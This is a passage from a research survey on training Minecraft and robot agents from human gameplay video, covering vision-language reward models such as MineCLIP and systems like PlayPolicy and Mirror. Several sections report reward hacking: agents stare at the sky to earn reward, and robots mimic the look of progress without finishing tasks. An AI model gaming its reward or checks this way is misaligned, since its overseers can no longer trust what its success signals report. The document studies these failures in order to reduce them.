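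Accurate labels probably weren't the main advantage. In a separate test, the team trained policies from scratch on early-game videos and varied the amount of contractor data used to train the inverse dynamics model. Crafting increased quickly up to 100 hours of contractor data, then levelled off. Even the best labels were inferred, so the test doesn't show what effect perfect labels would have had.

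The look of the game may have mattered more. The contractors recorded in the same game software that the researchers used for testing, whereas the web videos came from many different computers. When the team compared three sizes of policy before this extra training, the smallest made the most items, including some wooden tools, despite being the worst at predicting web videos. After the training, the order reversed and the largest did best. Within a few steps of training on house-building, all three became better at predicting the contractors' ordinary play. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger policies had become too closely fitted to the visual details of web video, and that the extra training quickly corrected this. If so, some of the 213-fold increase came from the policy recognising its surroundings better rather than from a change in what it tended to do.

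A fairer experiment would have the same contractors record equal amounts of two activities, such as building houses and keeping animals, in the same software. Differences between the policies trained on each activity would then be much easier to attribute to what people had been doing.

OpenAI says the team chose house-building because they hoped it would make early skills such as crafting tables more reliable. It did, but the policy only sometimes built a rudimentary shelter. It learned the contractors' preparations much more thoroughly than the goal they served. One likely reason is that the recordings all begin in a similar way, while the houses come later and vary.

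The number of tables also suggests this. If the original policy made 0.19 an hour in this comparison too, 213 times as many would be about 40 an hour, or seven times the contractors' average in ordinary play. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different test runs. Still, no one needs 40 crafting tables, and an agent that wanted a table would stop after making one. A policy that kept replaying the opening of a house-building session might well make this many. The policy's house-building examples last at most 20 minutes, so they don't cover how to spend the rest of an hour.

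The extra training also showed that the original policy had learned more than its untasked play revealed. Its untasked performance stopped improving a third of the way through training, but the longer it trained on web video, the better it performed after further training on house-building recordings. A network trained only on those recordings did far worse. Watching an agent play for an hour without a task is therefore a poor guide to what it could easily be trained to do.

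### Larger and newer collections

AI systems can now do far more in Minecraft than VPT could. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon recently killed the game's final enemy, the Ender Dragon, in about 27 hours. Researchers assigned them that goal, and the agents played by writing programs, so their success is weak evidence about what a policy trained on video does when nobody gives it a task.

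Training on video has also grown, mainly by adding more games. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of video that shows the player's controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. This let them read the actions from the display instead of inferring them from the game. The data covers more than 1,000 games, but unevenly. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, together more than a third of the 40,000 hours left after filtering, and action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the total.

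The controller display also affects who is in the data. It was originally popular mainly among speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible. Other players have since adopted it, but the team had to search deliberately for a balance of casual and competitive play. They then kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because a model trained on all the footage did nothing too often, as VPT had. This filter will have removed most of the footage in which players stop to look around. Compared with the beginners' guides that VPT learned from, these recordings probably contain more people who know exactly where they are going.

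NitroGen takes no instructions, so in a sense all its tests are untasked. The researchers place it at the start of one of 30 tasks, such as a boss fight or a route to a particular place, and people judge whether it succeeds. A success means that the model's default behaviour matched what the testers had in mind. But the score doesn't record what the model did when it failed, and the researchers chose tasks whose opening scene makes it fairly clear what to do, so most players would want the same thing. We would learn more about the model's goal distribution by placing it in an open field where players might do many different things.

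NitroGen also sees only the current frame, from which it produces the next 16 actions. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it earlier frames as well. Any purpose it appears to have must therefore come from what is on the screen at that moment. If it turns away from a locked door and nothing on the screen shows that the door exists, it cannot then be looking for the key because of the door. This makes NitroGen a clearer case of scene-driven action than VPT, which has some memory.

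Other teams record players specifically for training. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) introduces Open-P2P, a dataset and model for which experienced players recorded popular 3D games under instructions. The paper addresses a known fault of cloning, that a policy can learn to react to the wrong cue. For example, a policy that imitates drivers may learn to brake when the brake lights are on, because the two nearly always go together. Larger models trained on more data relied more consistently on the real causes of the players' actions. This should make a policy's behaviour more sensible, but reacting to the right cue isn't the same as having a goal. A policy could correctly learn to shoot because an enemy is approaching and still have no goal that lasts beyond the fight.

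Pantograph trained its model Pan on the largest collection of video, which is also the least well documented. Alex, a founder of the company, wrote on Hacker News that Pan had learned from about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, seven times as much as VPT. Pan fights monsters, builds walls and searches for things it has been shown in a picture. It takes a visual goal as input, and nobody picks the training goals by hand, which sounds much like hindsight relabelling. Alex argues that training this way "defines a good distribution of tasks". That may be true during training, but someone still supplies the goal when the model runs, as with Play-LMP. The post gives no figures for what Pan does, with or without a goal.

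*AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller but much more heavily annotated dataset of about 5,000 hours from 42 games. Paid staff recorded some of the play, and the rest came from online match recordings and earlier datasets, including Open-P2P and VPT. But the shooters Peacekeeper Elite, Valorant and two versions of Counter-Strike account for 82% of the source footage, so an agent that took its goals from this data would presumably spend much of its time looking for opponents to shoot.

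The annotations could help fill a gap in this research by letting researchers estimate how often people pursue each kind of goal in a given situation. A vision-language model divides each recording into stages, starting a new one whenever the player's objective or target seems to change. It describes what the player was trying to do and assigns the stage to one of 43 kinds of skill, such as scouting or taking cover. Two other models must approve every label. At least two human reviewers then inspected each of 500 labelled recordings, and 95.8% of their assessments were passes, though the labels are still guesses about intention based on behaviour.

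Researchers could apply the same labelling to an agent trained on the recordings and left to play for an hour, then compare the two sets of frequencies. Zhang and colleagues present the dataset without training an agent on it, and no one else appears to have made such a comparison. These models are also difficult to evaluate. *Learning to play* (2025), which describes a cloned agent that plays several 3D games and responds to text, lists quantitative evaluation across many games as an unsolved problem.

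## How do models trained on narrated video judge success?

A self-directed agent needs a measure of success, but VPT doesn't provide one, and most goals in an open game don't have one built in. A program can check whether the agent is carrying wool more easily than whether a pile of planks counts as a house. Narrated gameplay videos may offer a substitute for such checks, because what players say often relates to what is on the screen. A video-text reward model trained on these videos could score attempts at any goal that can be described in words.

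The best-known model of this kind is MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MINEDOJO*. They collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube and searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items. For each match, they paired a short passage of the surrounding speech with a clip of up to 16 seconds, centred on a moment within that passage. They trained MineCLIP on 640,000 of these pairs.

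MineCLIP has two encoders. One turns a text into a list of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for 16 frames of video. Both build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. The match score s(v, g) is high when the lists for clip v and text g point in similar directions. For a clip v with its own transcript g⁺, training minimises

L = −log [exp s(v, g⁺) / Σ_g exp s(v, g)],

where the sum runs over g⁺ and the transcripts of other clips in the batch. A matching term does the same for each text across the clips. The loss falls when a clip fits its own words better than words spoken over other clips. It contains no information about whether the player succeeded at anything.

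### Turning a match into a reward

While an agent practises, its latest 16 frames serve as the clip, and the window moves forward with every step. MineCLIP compares the clip with the goal and with several competing descriptions, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The reward is

r = max(P_G − 1/N, 0),

where P_G is the probability of the goal and N is the number of descriptions, including the goal. Subtracting 1/N removes what a random guess would earn.

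Suppose the goal is "shear a sheep", and the competing descriptions are "hunt a sheep", "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow". The agent walks up to a sheep holding shears, and the four match scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the goal is e³/(e³ + e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.64, so the reward is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. If the agent turns towards a cow and the probability drops to 0.09, the reward is 0.

The competing descriptions partly determine what counts as success. The same clip would earn 0.51 if "hunt a sheep" were removed from them. Including that description means the agent has to look like someone shearing a sheep, not just someone near one.

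Small changes to the reward formula had large effects. When Fan and colleagues used P_G alone as the reward, success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6%, and success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero. For objects that stay still, such as a portal, the standard formula could teach the agent to stare at the target without going closer, so the team instead rewarded the change in P_G from one step to the next. This version did badly with animals. Someone had to choose a formula to suit the type of goal, which would be awkward for an agent that invents its own goals.

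### Agreement with people

To check MineCLIP's judgement, the researchers had people label 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four creative tasks, for which the game provides no simple test of success. They averaged MineCLIP's score over each attempt and counted the attempt as a success if the average passed a cut-off. The F1 score combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the model accepted. MineCLIP's F1 scores, out of 100, were 98.7 for finding a portal, 100 for finding an ocean, 99.4 for digging a hole and 97.4 for laying carpet.

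These figures are impressive, but the tasks are simple and completing them visibly changes the scene. On YouTube clips of more complicated activities, MineCLIP scored 95.9 for riding a minecart, 91.4 for building a fence, 85.0 for a swimming pool, 78.7 for a farm and only 63.7 for a house. A model that accepted every clip would score 67 if successes and failures were equally common.

The test also scores whole attempts, whereas a learning agent needs feedback on which moments brought it closer to the goal. Reinforcement learning experiments are more informative about this. The table gives success rates for eight tasks that the game can check. The hand-written rewards use information from inside the game, such as the distance to the cow.

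| Task | Reward for success only | Success plus MineCLIP | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0% | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3% | 83.5% | 48.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0% | 12.1% | 52.3% |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| Fight a spider | 47.8% | 80.5% | 87.5% |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 0.0% | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

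MineCLIP clearly helped agents that would otherwise have had to succeed by chance. Fan and colleagues also call it competitive with hand-written rewards, because a statistical test found no significant difference. But with only eight tasks and three training runs for each, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and MineCLIP's results for sheep were much worse.

On the creative tasks, MineCLIP supplied the only reward and also classified each attempt as a success or failure. It classified 92% of attempts to dig a hole and 98% of attempts to lay carpet as successful. The F1 scores make these figures believable, but if an agent had learned to exploit an error in MineCLIP, those attempts would also have counted as successes.

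### What the model takes from the people who filmed

MineCLIP's human prior concerns what counts as success. The model should be most reliable for activities that people often film and narrate as they do them. Testing this inference would require comparing the number of training clips for each activity with the model's accuracy on it, and no such comparison appears to exist.

Being common in the videos is probably not enough for a task to be judged well. Players presumably film themselves building houses far more often than riding minecarts, yet MineCLIP's judgments matched people's much more closely for minecarts. A minecart ride looks much the same throughout, whereas a house takes a long time to build, its builder may talk about anything meanwhile, and a few seconds of video rarely show whether it is finished.

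The narration also doesn't always match the picture. A player chopping wood might say, "We'll need beds tonight, so I'm off to shear some sheep." MineCLIP would then learn to connect shearing sheep with a picture of a tree. *LiFT* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that many of the videos explain an action long after it happens. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports many clips whose words had nothing to do with the picture. Neither paper reports how often these mismatches happen.

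Jiang and colleagues tested whether matching narration to video more closely helps. They made new transcripts, split the videos into clips at scene changes, and kept the half in which words and picture agreed best. Agents rewarded by a model trained on these clips successfully hunted a cow in 17.3% of attempts, compared with 4.0% when the model was trained on a random sample. The results varied a lot between runs, and the gain was only about three percentage points for milking cows and shearing sheep. The filter used MineCLIP to judge which clips matched, so it may have kept some of MineCLIP's mistakes.

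The videos can also affect how an agent moves. People usually turn the camera smoothly, whereas an agent early in training moves it jerkily. Fan and colleagues found that MineCLIP's rewards became much less reliable on such footage, so they added a training penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's action probabilities. A movement that works could therefore receive less reward only because no human player moves that way.

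### Seeing the cow and catching it

Even with well-matched clips, a model can learn to associate "hunt a cow" with just the sight of a cow. Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, so an agent that has found a cow has little reason to chase it. When the task was to hunt a chicken, agents trained with the original MineCLIP never succeeded and tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because this earned them reward.

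Their model, CLIP4MC, uses the size of the target in the picture as a rough measure of progress. When the target is small, training sometimes swaps the clip for one that doesn't match the words. The probability of a swap is

p = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − A/A₀),

where A is the target's area in the picture and A₀ is a threshold. A cow that fills a quarter of the threshold area leads to a swap 37.5% of the time, and a cow that reaches the threshold never does. CLIP4MC therefore learns to give lower scores to distant cows, and an agent can earn more by approaching.

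The three models did about equally well at milking and shearing. CLIP4MC had a modest lead in fights and its largest lead in hunts, where the animal runs away after the first blow.

| Hunt | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

These are averages over four runs, some of which differed widely, but CLIP4MC came out ahead for every animal. The improvement came partly from an assumption that the researchers supplied themselves rather than learned from the narration, that an agent must get close to its target before it can do anything with it. This assumption doesn't help judge what happens after the agent arrives, since a nearby cow fills the picture whether or not anyone has hit it. A task like "build a house" may have no target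 to approach.

They also found that being better at matching text to clips does not guarantee better rewards. A version of MineCLIP trained on clips that had not been filtered for target size was better at finding the right text for a clip, but agents that learned from its rewards were worse at hunting cows.

### Do larger models give better rewards?

If these models judge poorly because they miss visual detail, larger ones might do better. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) tested this with CLIP-style models trained on captioned images instead of narrated gameplay. The agents had to find, lift or place objects in a simulated home, or open apps on a simulated phone. An agent received a reward of 1 when the probability the model assigned to its goal passed a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

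Models ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger models separated successes from failures more accurately on recorded attempts in the home, and agents trained with them scored higher on the environment's true reward. A gap remained between the model's reward and the true reward. The researchers saw no reward hacking, in which the model's score keeps rising while true performance falls, but note that this holds only for the amount of training they did.

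The wording of the goal also mattered. On the phone, descriptions such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because captions usually describe pictures and rarely give commands. So this kind of model also has a human prior from how people write captions.

### When a language model sets the tasks

Researchers wrote the goals in all these experiments. LiFT comes closer to a self-directed agent. A language model, Vicuna-13B, receives a list of nearby blocks and creatures, along with the item in the agent's hand, and proposes an interesting task. MineCLIP rewards the agent for carrying it out, and the agent's policy starts from VPT. Human data therefore shapes which goals the agent tries, how it pursues them and what counts as success.

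The language model proposed one task for each of 40 starting situations before training began, so the agent did not adjust its goals as it improved. Many proposals were sensible, such as milking a cow when the agent held a bucket. But when the agent had a sword and a sheep was nearby, the language model sometimes suggested shearing the sheep, which requires shears. MineCLIP might still reward the agent for walking up to the sheep, and nothing in the system would reveal that the task was impossible.

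Nam and colleagues gave the trained LiFT agent eight tasks written by people, with the necessary tools and creatures close by. It succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 19% for VPT without further training and 14% for an agent trained to seek out varied scenes. Only the LiFT agent could read the instructions, which explains part of the gap. An agent that practised tasks written by people under the same reward is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 49% of attempts. The tasks chosen by the language model were evidently good enough for this test.

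The rewards were a bigger problem, because MineCLIP's score was often high for behaviour related to the task but not highest at the moment that decided success. Nam and colleagues partly made up for this by averaging the score over several steps and rewarding the agent only when the average beat its previous best in that attempt. A likely benefit is that the agent earns nothing more by continuing to look at a sheep it has already seen clearly. In a shorter round of training, the full system succeeded 42% of the time, and removing the correction lowered this to 33%. An agent that started from a random policy instead of VPT never succeeded.

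### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

MineCLIP is still in use. *FOUNDER* (2025) uses MineCLIP's reward formula as a baseline, and the Minecraft agent STEVE-1 uses the model to represent goals. But many newer systems get their rewards from general vision-language models. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, for example, gets its rewards from Gemini.

MineCLIP did poorly in a recent retest. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed several models pairs of images from four Minecraft tasks and asked which image was closer to the goal. MineCLIP was right 39% to 56% of the time, which is about chance, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 76% to 82% of the time. Single images may put MineCLIP at a disadvantage, since it learned from video clips.

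Agents that Chen and colleagues trained only on MineCLIP's score also did poorly. They succeeded at milking a cow in 31% of attempts and at fighting a spider in 11%. Jiang and colleagues had reported over 80% on both tasks with the same model, but their agents also received a reward for real success. Chen and colleagues also left out a step of the original method in which agents imitate their own best attempts. The contrast suggests that MineCLIP works mainly as a hint, and that agents need another signal to confirm success.

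Chen and colleagues' own method rewards the agent when the current frame looks closer to the goal than the frame from 16 steps earlier. They train this comparison on Gemini's judgements and combine it with a score for the current frame alone. Agents milked the cow in 95% of attempts and hunted it in 52%, though each figure rests on only 15 attempts. Learning to compare frames directly worked better than subtracting one frame's score from another's, which may be why rewarding the change in MineCLIP's score had failed on the animal tasks.

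Similar errors occur with robots. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the monkey held above the towel, but only two out of five to a robot that did pull a drawer open. *MARVL* (2026) reports that CLIP-style rewards still vary with details unrelated to progress. Sensitivity to wording also persists. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns reward models that judge the same attempt differently when the goal is rephrased.

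One remedy is to withhold reward when the model is unsure. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes in a check of 40 attempts. *RARM* (2026) compares an attempt with a reference video and gives no reward for uncertain matches. Neither method helps when a model is confidently wrong.

Learning agents are good at finding behaviour that a judge mistakes for progress. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. Robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. Most failures with these models were due to reward hacking, in which the robots did things that looked like progress but did not complete the task. In one common error, a model gave credit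 because the gripper was near an object or lined up with it.

Schroeder and colleagues' own model reached the same success rate on 24 tasks. They trained it on successful demonstrations and on simulated attempts that went wrong partway through. They could not make the robot fail in real videos, so they played stretches backwards to show progress being undone. When they removed the simulated failures from the training data, reward hacking increased substantially, because the model scored scenes too highly when they only looked close to the goal.

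## Can an agent continue human play on its own?

With hindsight relabelling, an agent can learn from its own attempts without a judge of success, because it treats whatever each attempt led to as that attempt's goal. In principle, a robot could learn from a short recording of human play, then keep playing and train on the results without a person steering it for hours. But a policy cloned from human play only imitates what people did in the recording, so it isn't obvious that its own play would teach the robot anything new.

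### A robot that clones the player

*Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* tested the idea in Play-LMP's simulated desk environment. It used behavioural cloning on 32 minutes of human play to train a policy π(a | s), which receives the current state but no goal.

The researchers generated play by setting the desk to a random state from the human recording, running the policy for a minute, and starting again from another state. In one example, the arm presses the red button twice, then the blue and green ones, slides the door, sweeps the block aside, slides the door again and picks up the block.

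A second, goal-conditioned policy then learned from both the human play and ten hours of this cloned play, using the Play-LMP method from *Learning Latent Plans* (2019). It succeeded in 74.6% of attempts across the 18 test tasks, compared with 65.6% for a policy trained only on the 32 minutes of human play.

The new information probably came from the simulator. Suppose the person always pushed the block at its centre, but the slightly inaccurate clone pushes it near one end. The block turns instead of sliding, and hindsight relabelling makes this a correct example of how to turn a block. The clone can produce such examples just by repeating familiar movements in slightly unfamiliar situations.

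Adding low-quality data reduced performance. Random movements with the same average and spread as the person's actions lowered it, and adding more of them lowered it further. Poor clones also did harm. With ten hours of cloned play from smaller networks, success fell to between 54.2% and 60.3%, which is lower than with no cloned play. Ten hours of cloned play make up about 95% of the combined data, so a poor clone's actions can easily outweigh the person's.

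An hour of human play still seems to raise success much more than an hour of cloned play. In the 2019 study, extending human play from 30 minutes to as much as three hours raised success by about 14 percentage points, while the ten hours of cloned play in the other study raised it by nine. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different starting points.

### New states and useful practice

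The researchers also counted how many distinct combinations of object positions the cloned play reached, with the 2019 study's method. The clone kept finding combinations that were missing from the human recording, and the total rose almost linearly for tens of hours.

The person reached new combinations 10 to 16 times faster than the clone, so ten hours of cloned play added about as many as 40 to 60 minutes at the person's rate. This comparison favors the person, whose count started from zero, when every combination was new, while the clone got credit only for combinations the person had not already reached. A fairer test would have counted the new combinations the person reached in another half hour of play.

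The count also did not reliably indicate what the goal-conditioned policy learned. When the researchers restarted the clone more often, it reached more new combinations, but policies trained on its play did worse. They suspect that longer episodes take the clone further from what the person did. Another possibility is that short episodes mostly add small variations on familiar scenes, because each restart returns the desk to a scene from the human recording. Such variations can still raise the count, since nudging the block is enough to reach a new combination.

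Some of the cloned play was useless because the arm drifted out of the camera's view or hardly moved. A bored person would have tried something else, but the policy has no measure of boredom and samples every action the same way.

### Exploring where people touch things

Teleoperated play requires someone to steer a particular robot, but researchers have also guided robots' exploration with ordinary videos of people using their hands. In *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023) trained a model called VRB to predict where a person would touch a scene and how the hand would move afterwards.

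To make the training examples, a program finds the first frame in which a hand touches an object, marks the points of contact, and traces the hand's path from there. It then transfers these marks to a frame from before the person came into view, since a robot will see scenes without human hands. Given a picture of a closed drawer, the trained model should propose touching the handle and pulling outwards.

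A robot can explore by trying these proposals. In one experiment, it ranked its attempts by how much the scene changed, ignoring the parts of the image showing the robot. It then drew some of its next attempts from a distribution fitted to the highest-ranked ones, and the rest from VRB. The change in the scene acted as an intrinsic reward, while the human videos determined which places the robot tried first.

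Bahl and colleagues counted how often the robot happened to reach the state in a goal image it had never been shown. With VRB, this happened 3 to 10 times as often as with random exploration or an earlier contact-prediction method. The videos narrowed where the robot touched, which helped it achieve more of the tested outcomes. But the researchers had chosen outcomes that people care about, such as an open door, so the test favours a robot guided by human interests. It doesn't show that the robot reached a wider range of outcomes.

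*Structured World Models from Human Videos* (2023) used a similar idea for planning. Its system, SWIM, trains a world model on internet videos of people handling objects, then adjusts the model using robot data without rewards. To reach a goal, SWIM searches for a sequence of contacts and movements that the model predicts will work.

### A robot hand that plays with a cube

*PlayPolicy* combines a policy cloned from human play with a world model, and applies them to the difficult skill of turning a cube in one hand. A person wearing a sensor glove steers a robot hand with 22 joints, playing with the cube without trying to reach any particular orientation. Behavioural cloning turns minutes of this recorded play into a play policy, which then plays alone for hours. A world model learns from the policy's play to predict how the cube will move after a series of actions.

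A goal enters only after all this training, when someone asks for a particular orientation o_g. A planner samples 1,024 short action sequences from the play policy, and the world model predicts the frames or cube positions that would follow each one. The planner then picks sequence

i* = argmaxᵢ maxₖ r(ôᵢ,ₖ, o_g),

where ôᵢ,ₖ is the predicted result of sequence i after k steps and r measures how well it matches the goal. In other words, it picks the sequence that is predicted to pass closest to the goal at some point. The hand carries out the first part of that sequence, and the planner starts again from wherever the cube has ended up.

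The table shows how often the cube came within 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians (about 23, 34 or 46 degrees) of the goal. Every trial began with the cube more than 90 degrees away from it.

| Setting | Method | 0.4 rad | 0.6 rad | 0.8 rad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | Random joint movements | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real hand | Random walk matched for rotation speed | 6.3% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Real hand | Play policy alone | 20.9% | 38.3% | 54.1% |
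| Real hand | Play policy with planning | 68.6% | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| Simulation | Play policy alone | 15.6% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Simulation | Hindsight cloning | 25.8% | 53.9% | 71.9% |
| Simulation | Play policy with planning | 72.7% | 91.4% | 96.1% |

The play policy isn't given the goal, so on its own it succeeds only by chance. A cube that turns faster passes through more orientations and so comes close to the goal more often. A play policy could therefore beat random finger movements just by keeping the cube moving. To rule this out, the researchers compared it with a random walk in which the cube turned at the same average speed but in random directions. The play policy still came within 0.6 radians of the goal more than three times as often, so its advantage must come from the pattern of the turns.

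The researchers attribute this pattern to the contacts and changes of grip that the policy learned from the person. But persistence might explain part of it, since someone rolling a cube between their fingers tends to keep turning it the same way for a while. At 3 degrees a step, a cube turned in one direction rotates 300 degrees in 100 steps, while one turned in a random direction at each step typically ends up only about 30 degrees from where it started. A second random walk, matched for persistence as well as speed, would show how much of the advantage depends on skilled handling.

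### What the planner adds

Planning more than doubled the success rate at 0.6 radians, but the planner can only choose among movements that the play policy proposes. A batch of 1,024 samples has a 64% chance of containing a useful movement if the policy produces it once in 1,000 samples, but only a 1% chance if the policy produces it once in 100,000. Planning can therefore make a rare human movement common, but it helps little with movements the person almost never made.

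The world model does not have to be very accurate. As autonomous play on the real hand increased from about half an hour to five hours, its average prediction error over 50 steps fell from 35.0 to 28.4 degrees, with most of the improvement in the first two hours. Assuming the cube stays still gives an error of 38.6 degrees. Frequent replanning probably makes up for much of the remaining error, since each new plan starts from the cube's actual position.

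In simulation, hindsight cloning, which works like Play-GCBC, did much worse than the planner with the same autonomous play data. The planner predicts the results of many actions and compares them before choosing one, while hindsight cloning chooses an action without predicting its result.

The paper's abstract describes a 69.6% improvement over hindsight cloning as a real-world result, but this appears to be a mistake. The figure is the relative increase from 53.9% to 91.4%, both measured in simulation, and the researchers did not test hindsight cloning on the real hand. The claim that the system needed 490 times less interaction than reinforcement learning also comes from simulation, where reinforcement learning eventually placed the cube more precisely, reaching 86.7% at 0.4 radians compared with 72.7% for planning.

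The real-world results are also provisional. According to the conclusion, they need a fixed test protocol and uncertainty estimates before they can support a final claim about success, and a comparison with curiosity-driven exploration is still to be added. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that human play beats random movement, but not that it beats a good exploration method that uses no human data.

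### Learning to act out a video

In *PlayPolicy*, the human recording supplies movements. Human recordings can also show what should happen next and leave the agent to discover the movements. A video planner generates the next frames of a successful attempt, and the agent tries to reproduce them through its own actions. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a planner for a Minecraft agent called Mirror in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*.

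They started with Cosmos3, a general video model from NVIDIA, and trained it on 2,946 hours of the contractors' recordings from the VPT project. VPT's own inverse dynamics model had learned from recorded key presses. Mirror's learns only from actions that the agent itself has carried out. It begins with an image encoder trained on other video, but has no idea what any key does. The agent repeats five steps:

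1. The planner looks at the recent frames and generates the next 1.6 seconds of play.
2. The action model guesses which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames.
3. The program adds some random noise to the guess, and the agent carries out the result.
4. The game shows what actually happens.
5. The action model trains on the actual frames, with the actions just carried out as the correct answer.

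The training loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where aₜ is the action the agent took and oₜ₊₁ is the frame that really followed, whatever the planner had shown. Suppose the planner shows the player walking towards a tree, but the agent presses the wrong key and jumps. The jump is now a correct example of how to jump, which will be useful when a later plan includes one. Meanwhile the planner generates a new video from the agent's actual position, so the mistake does not ruin the rest of the attempt.

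Noise matters most at a milestone that the agent has never passed. Suppose the agent can reach a tree but has never broken a block. The planner shows the trunk cracking and disappearing. The action model has no example of this and picks the wrong action, so the trunk stays intact. The planner then shows the same thing again, and without noise the agent might stand there indefinitely. With noise, the agent eventually holds down the attack button long enough to break the block, which gives the action model its first example.

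The VPT team's estimate that random attacks would almost never yield a log assumes an independent coin toss at every frame. Mirror's noise changes slowly, so a pressed button tends to stay pressed. If a button had a 98% chance of staying down from one frame to the next, it would stay down for 60 frames about 30% of the time.

Noise also keeps the agent from abandoning actions altogether. The action model learns from its own behaviour, so if it stopped pressing some button, examples of that button would disappear from its training data and it would become even less likely to press it.

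Mirror's action model, which learned by following human video, completed more tasks than one trained on random movement. Ryu and colleagues connected each model to the same planner and gave it short written tasks in two new worlds. Mirror's model succeeded in 64% of attempts and the randomly trained model in 42%. In the woodland world, Mirror's model chopped a tree in all ten attempts and dug a hole in nine out of ten, while the randomly trained model never did either. The randomly trained model did better at entering a cave, which mostly requires walking.

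### Waterfalls and iron pickaxes

Ryu and colleagues also tested Mirror on BASALT, a set of Minecraft tasks that are hard to score automatically. In one task, the player has to make a beautiful waterfall and take an attractive picture of it. For each task, they trained the planner further on videos of people doing it, then let the agent practise for five hours of game time.

Mirror found a cave in 82% of tests and made a waterfall in 36%. A policy based on VPT, trained by cloning with recorded actions, scored 27% and 0%, and people scored 95% and 100%. There were only 11 test worlds, so Mirror's scores presumably represent nine caves and four waterfalls. Mirror never built an animal pen or a village house.

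Mirror learned from human videos both how to make a waterfall and when to stop. The players had ended each recording by pressing the Escape key, and the researchers trained the planner to predict a grey screen at that moment. In the waterfall test, a grey screen in the plan ended the attempt. The scoring required only that the agent had placed the water and that the waterfall was in view in the last frame, not that the result was beautiful.

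A longer task was to survive in a new world and work towards a diamond. This can take up to an hour, which was too long for the planner to cover, so the researchers divided the task into 16 subgoals, such as collecting logs and crafting a stone pickaxe. A hand-written program read the agent's inventory and chose the planner's next item. The researchers had trained the planner on stretches of human footage leading up to each item.

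After 140 hours of its own play, Mirror crafted a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of hour-long tests and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%, but did not obtain a diamond in these tests, where it could continue after dying. When the researchers counted only the first 30 minutes, or up to the first death if that came sooner, it made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of tests. Under those rules and after similar practice, the reinforcement learning agent Dreamer V3 did so in 1.7%, despite receiving rewards for progress and playing with simplified crafting and faster mining.

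Mirror received no reward, but the training program used the inventory to measure its progress. The program set deadlines for four milestones and saved worlds in which the agent had reached the stone pickaxe. Some later episodes began from those worlds.

### Whose goals is Mirror pursuing?

Mirror isn't a self-directed agent, because the researchers chose the overall task and their program chose the next item. Human footage supplied the smaller goals along the way, down to what the screen should look like a second from now. For example, when the program selects a log as the next item, it doesn't specify whether to walk around a pond or swim across it. The planner shows one way, based on what players in the footage did.

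The researchers can adjust how much influence the instruction has. The planner makes one prediction with the written subgoal, c, and one without it, u, and combines them as

u + w(c − u).

The weight w is normally 7, which exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. When the agent gets hurt, the program lowers w to 0.01, so the planner almost ignores the subgoal and shows what players typically do when hurt, such as fighting or running away. Nobody had to write a rule for either response. The program also lowers w at times during training, so that when Mirror's agent is stuck on a subgoal, it explores by trying other things that people do.

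Human footage also limits how far the agent gets. The training clips include 153 hours leading up to cobblestone but only 9.5 hours leading up to diamond. An unskilled agent also ends up in situations that players rarely experience, for which the planner has little training data. To test whether the planner was the main obstacle, Ryu and colleagues replaced it with a VPT policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. This policy played ahead in a copy of the game, and Mirror received the resulting frames but not the key presses. Starting from scratch, the agent obtained diamonds after about 80 hours of play. The learning loop could evidently go further with better frames to follow.

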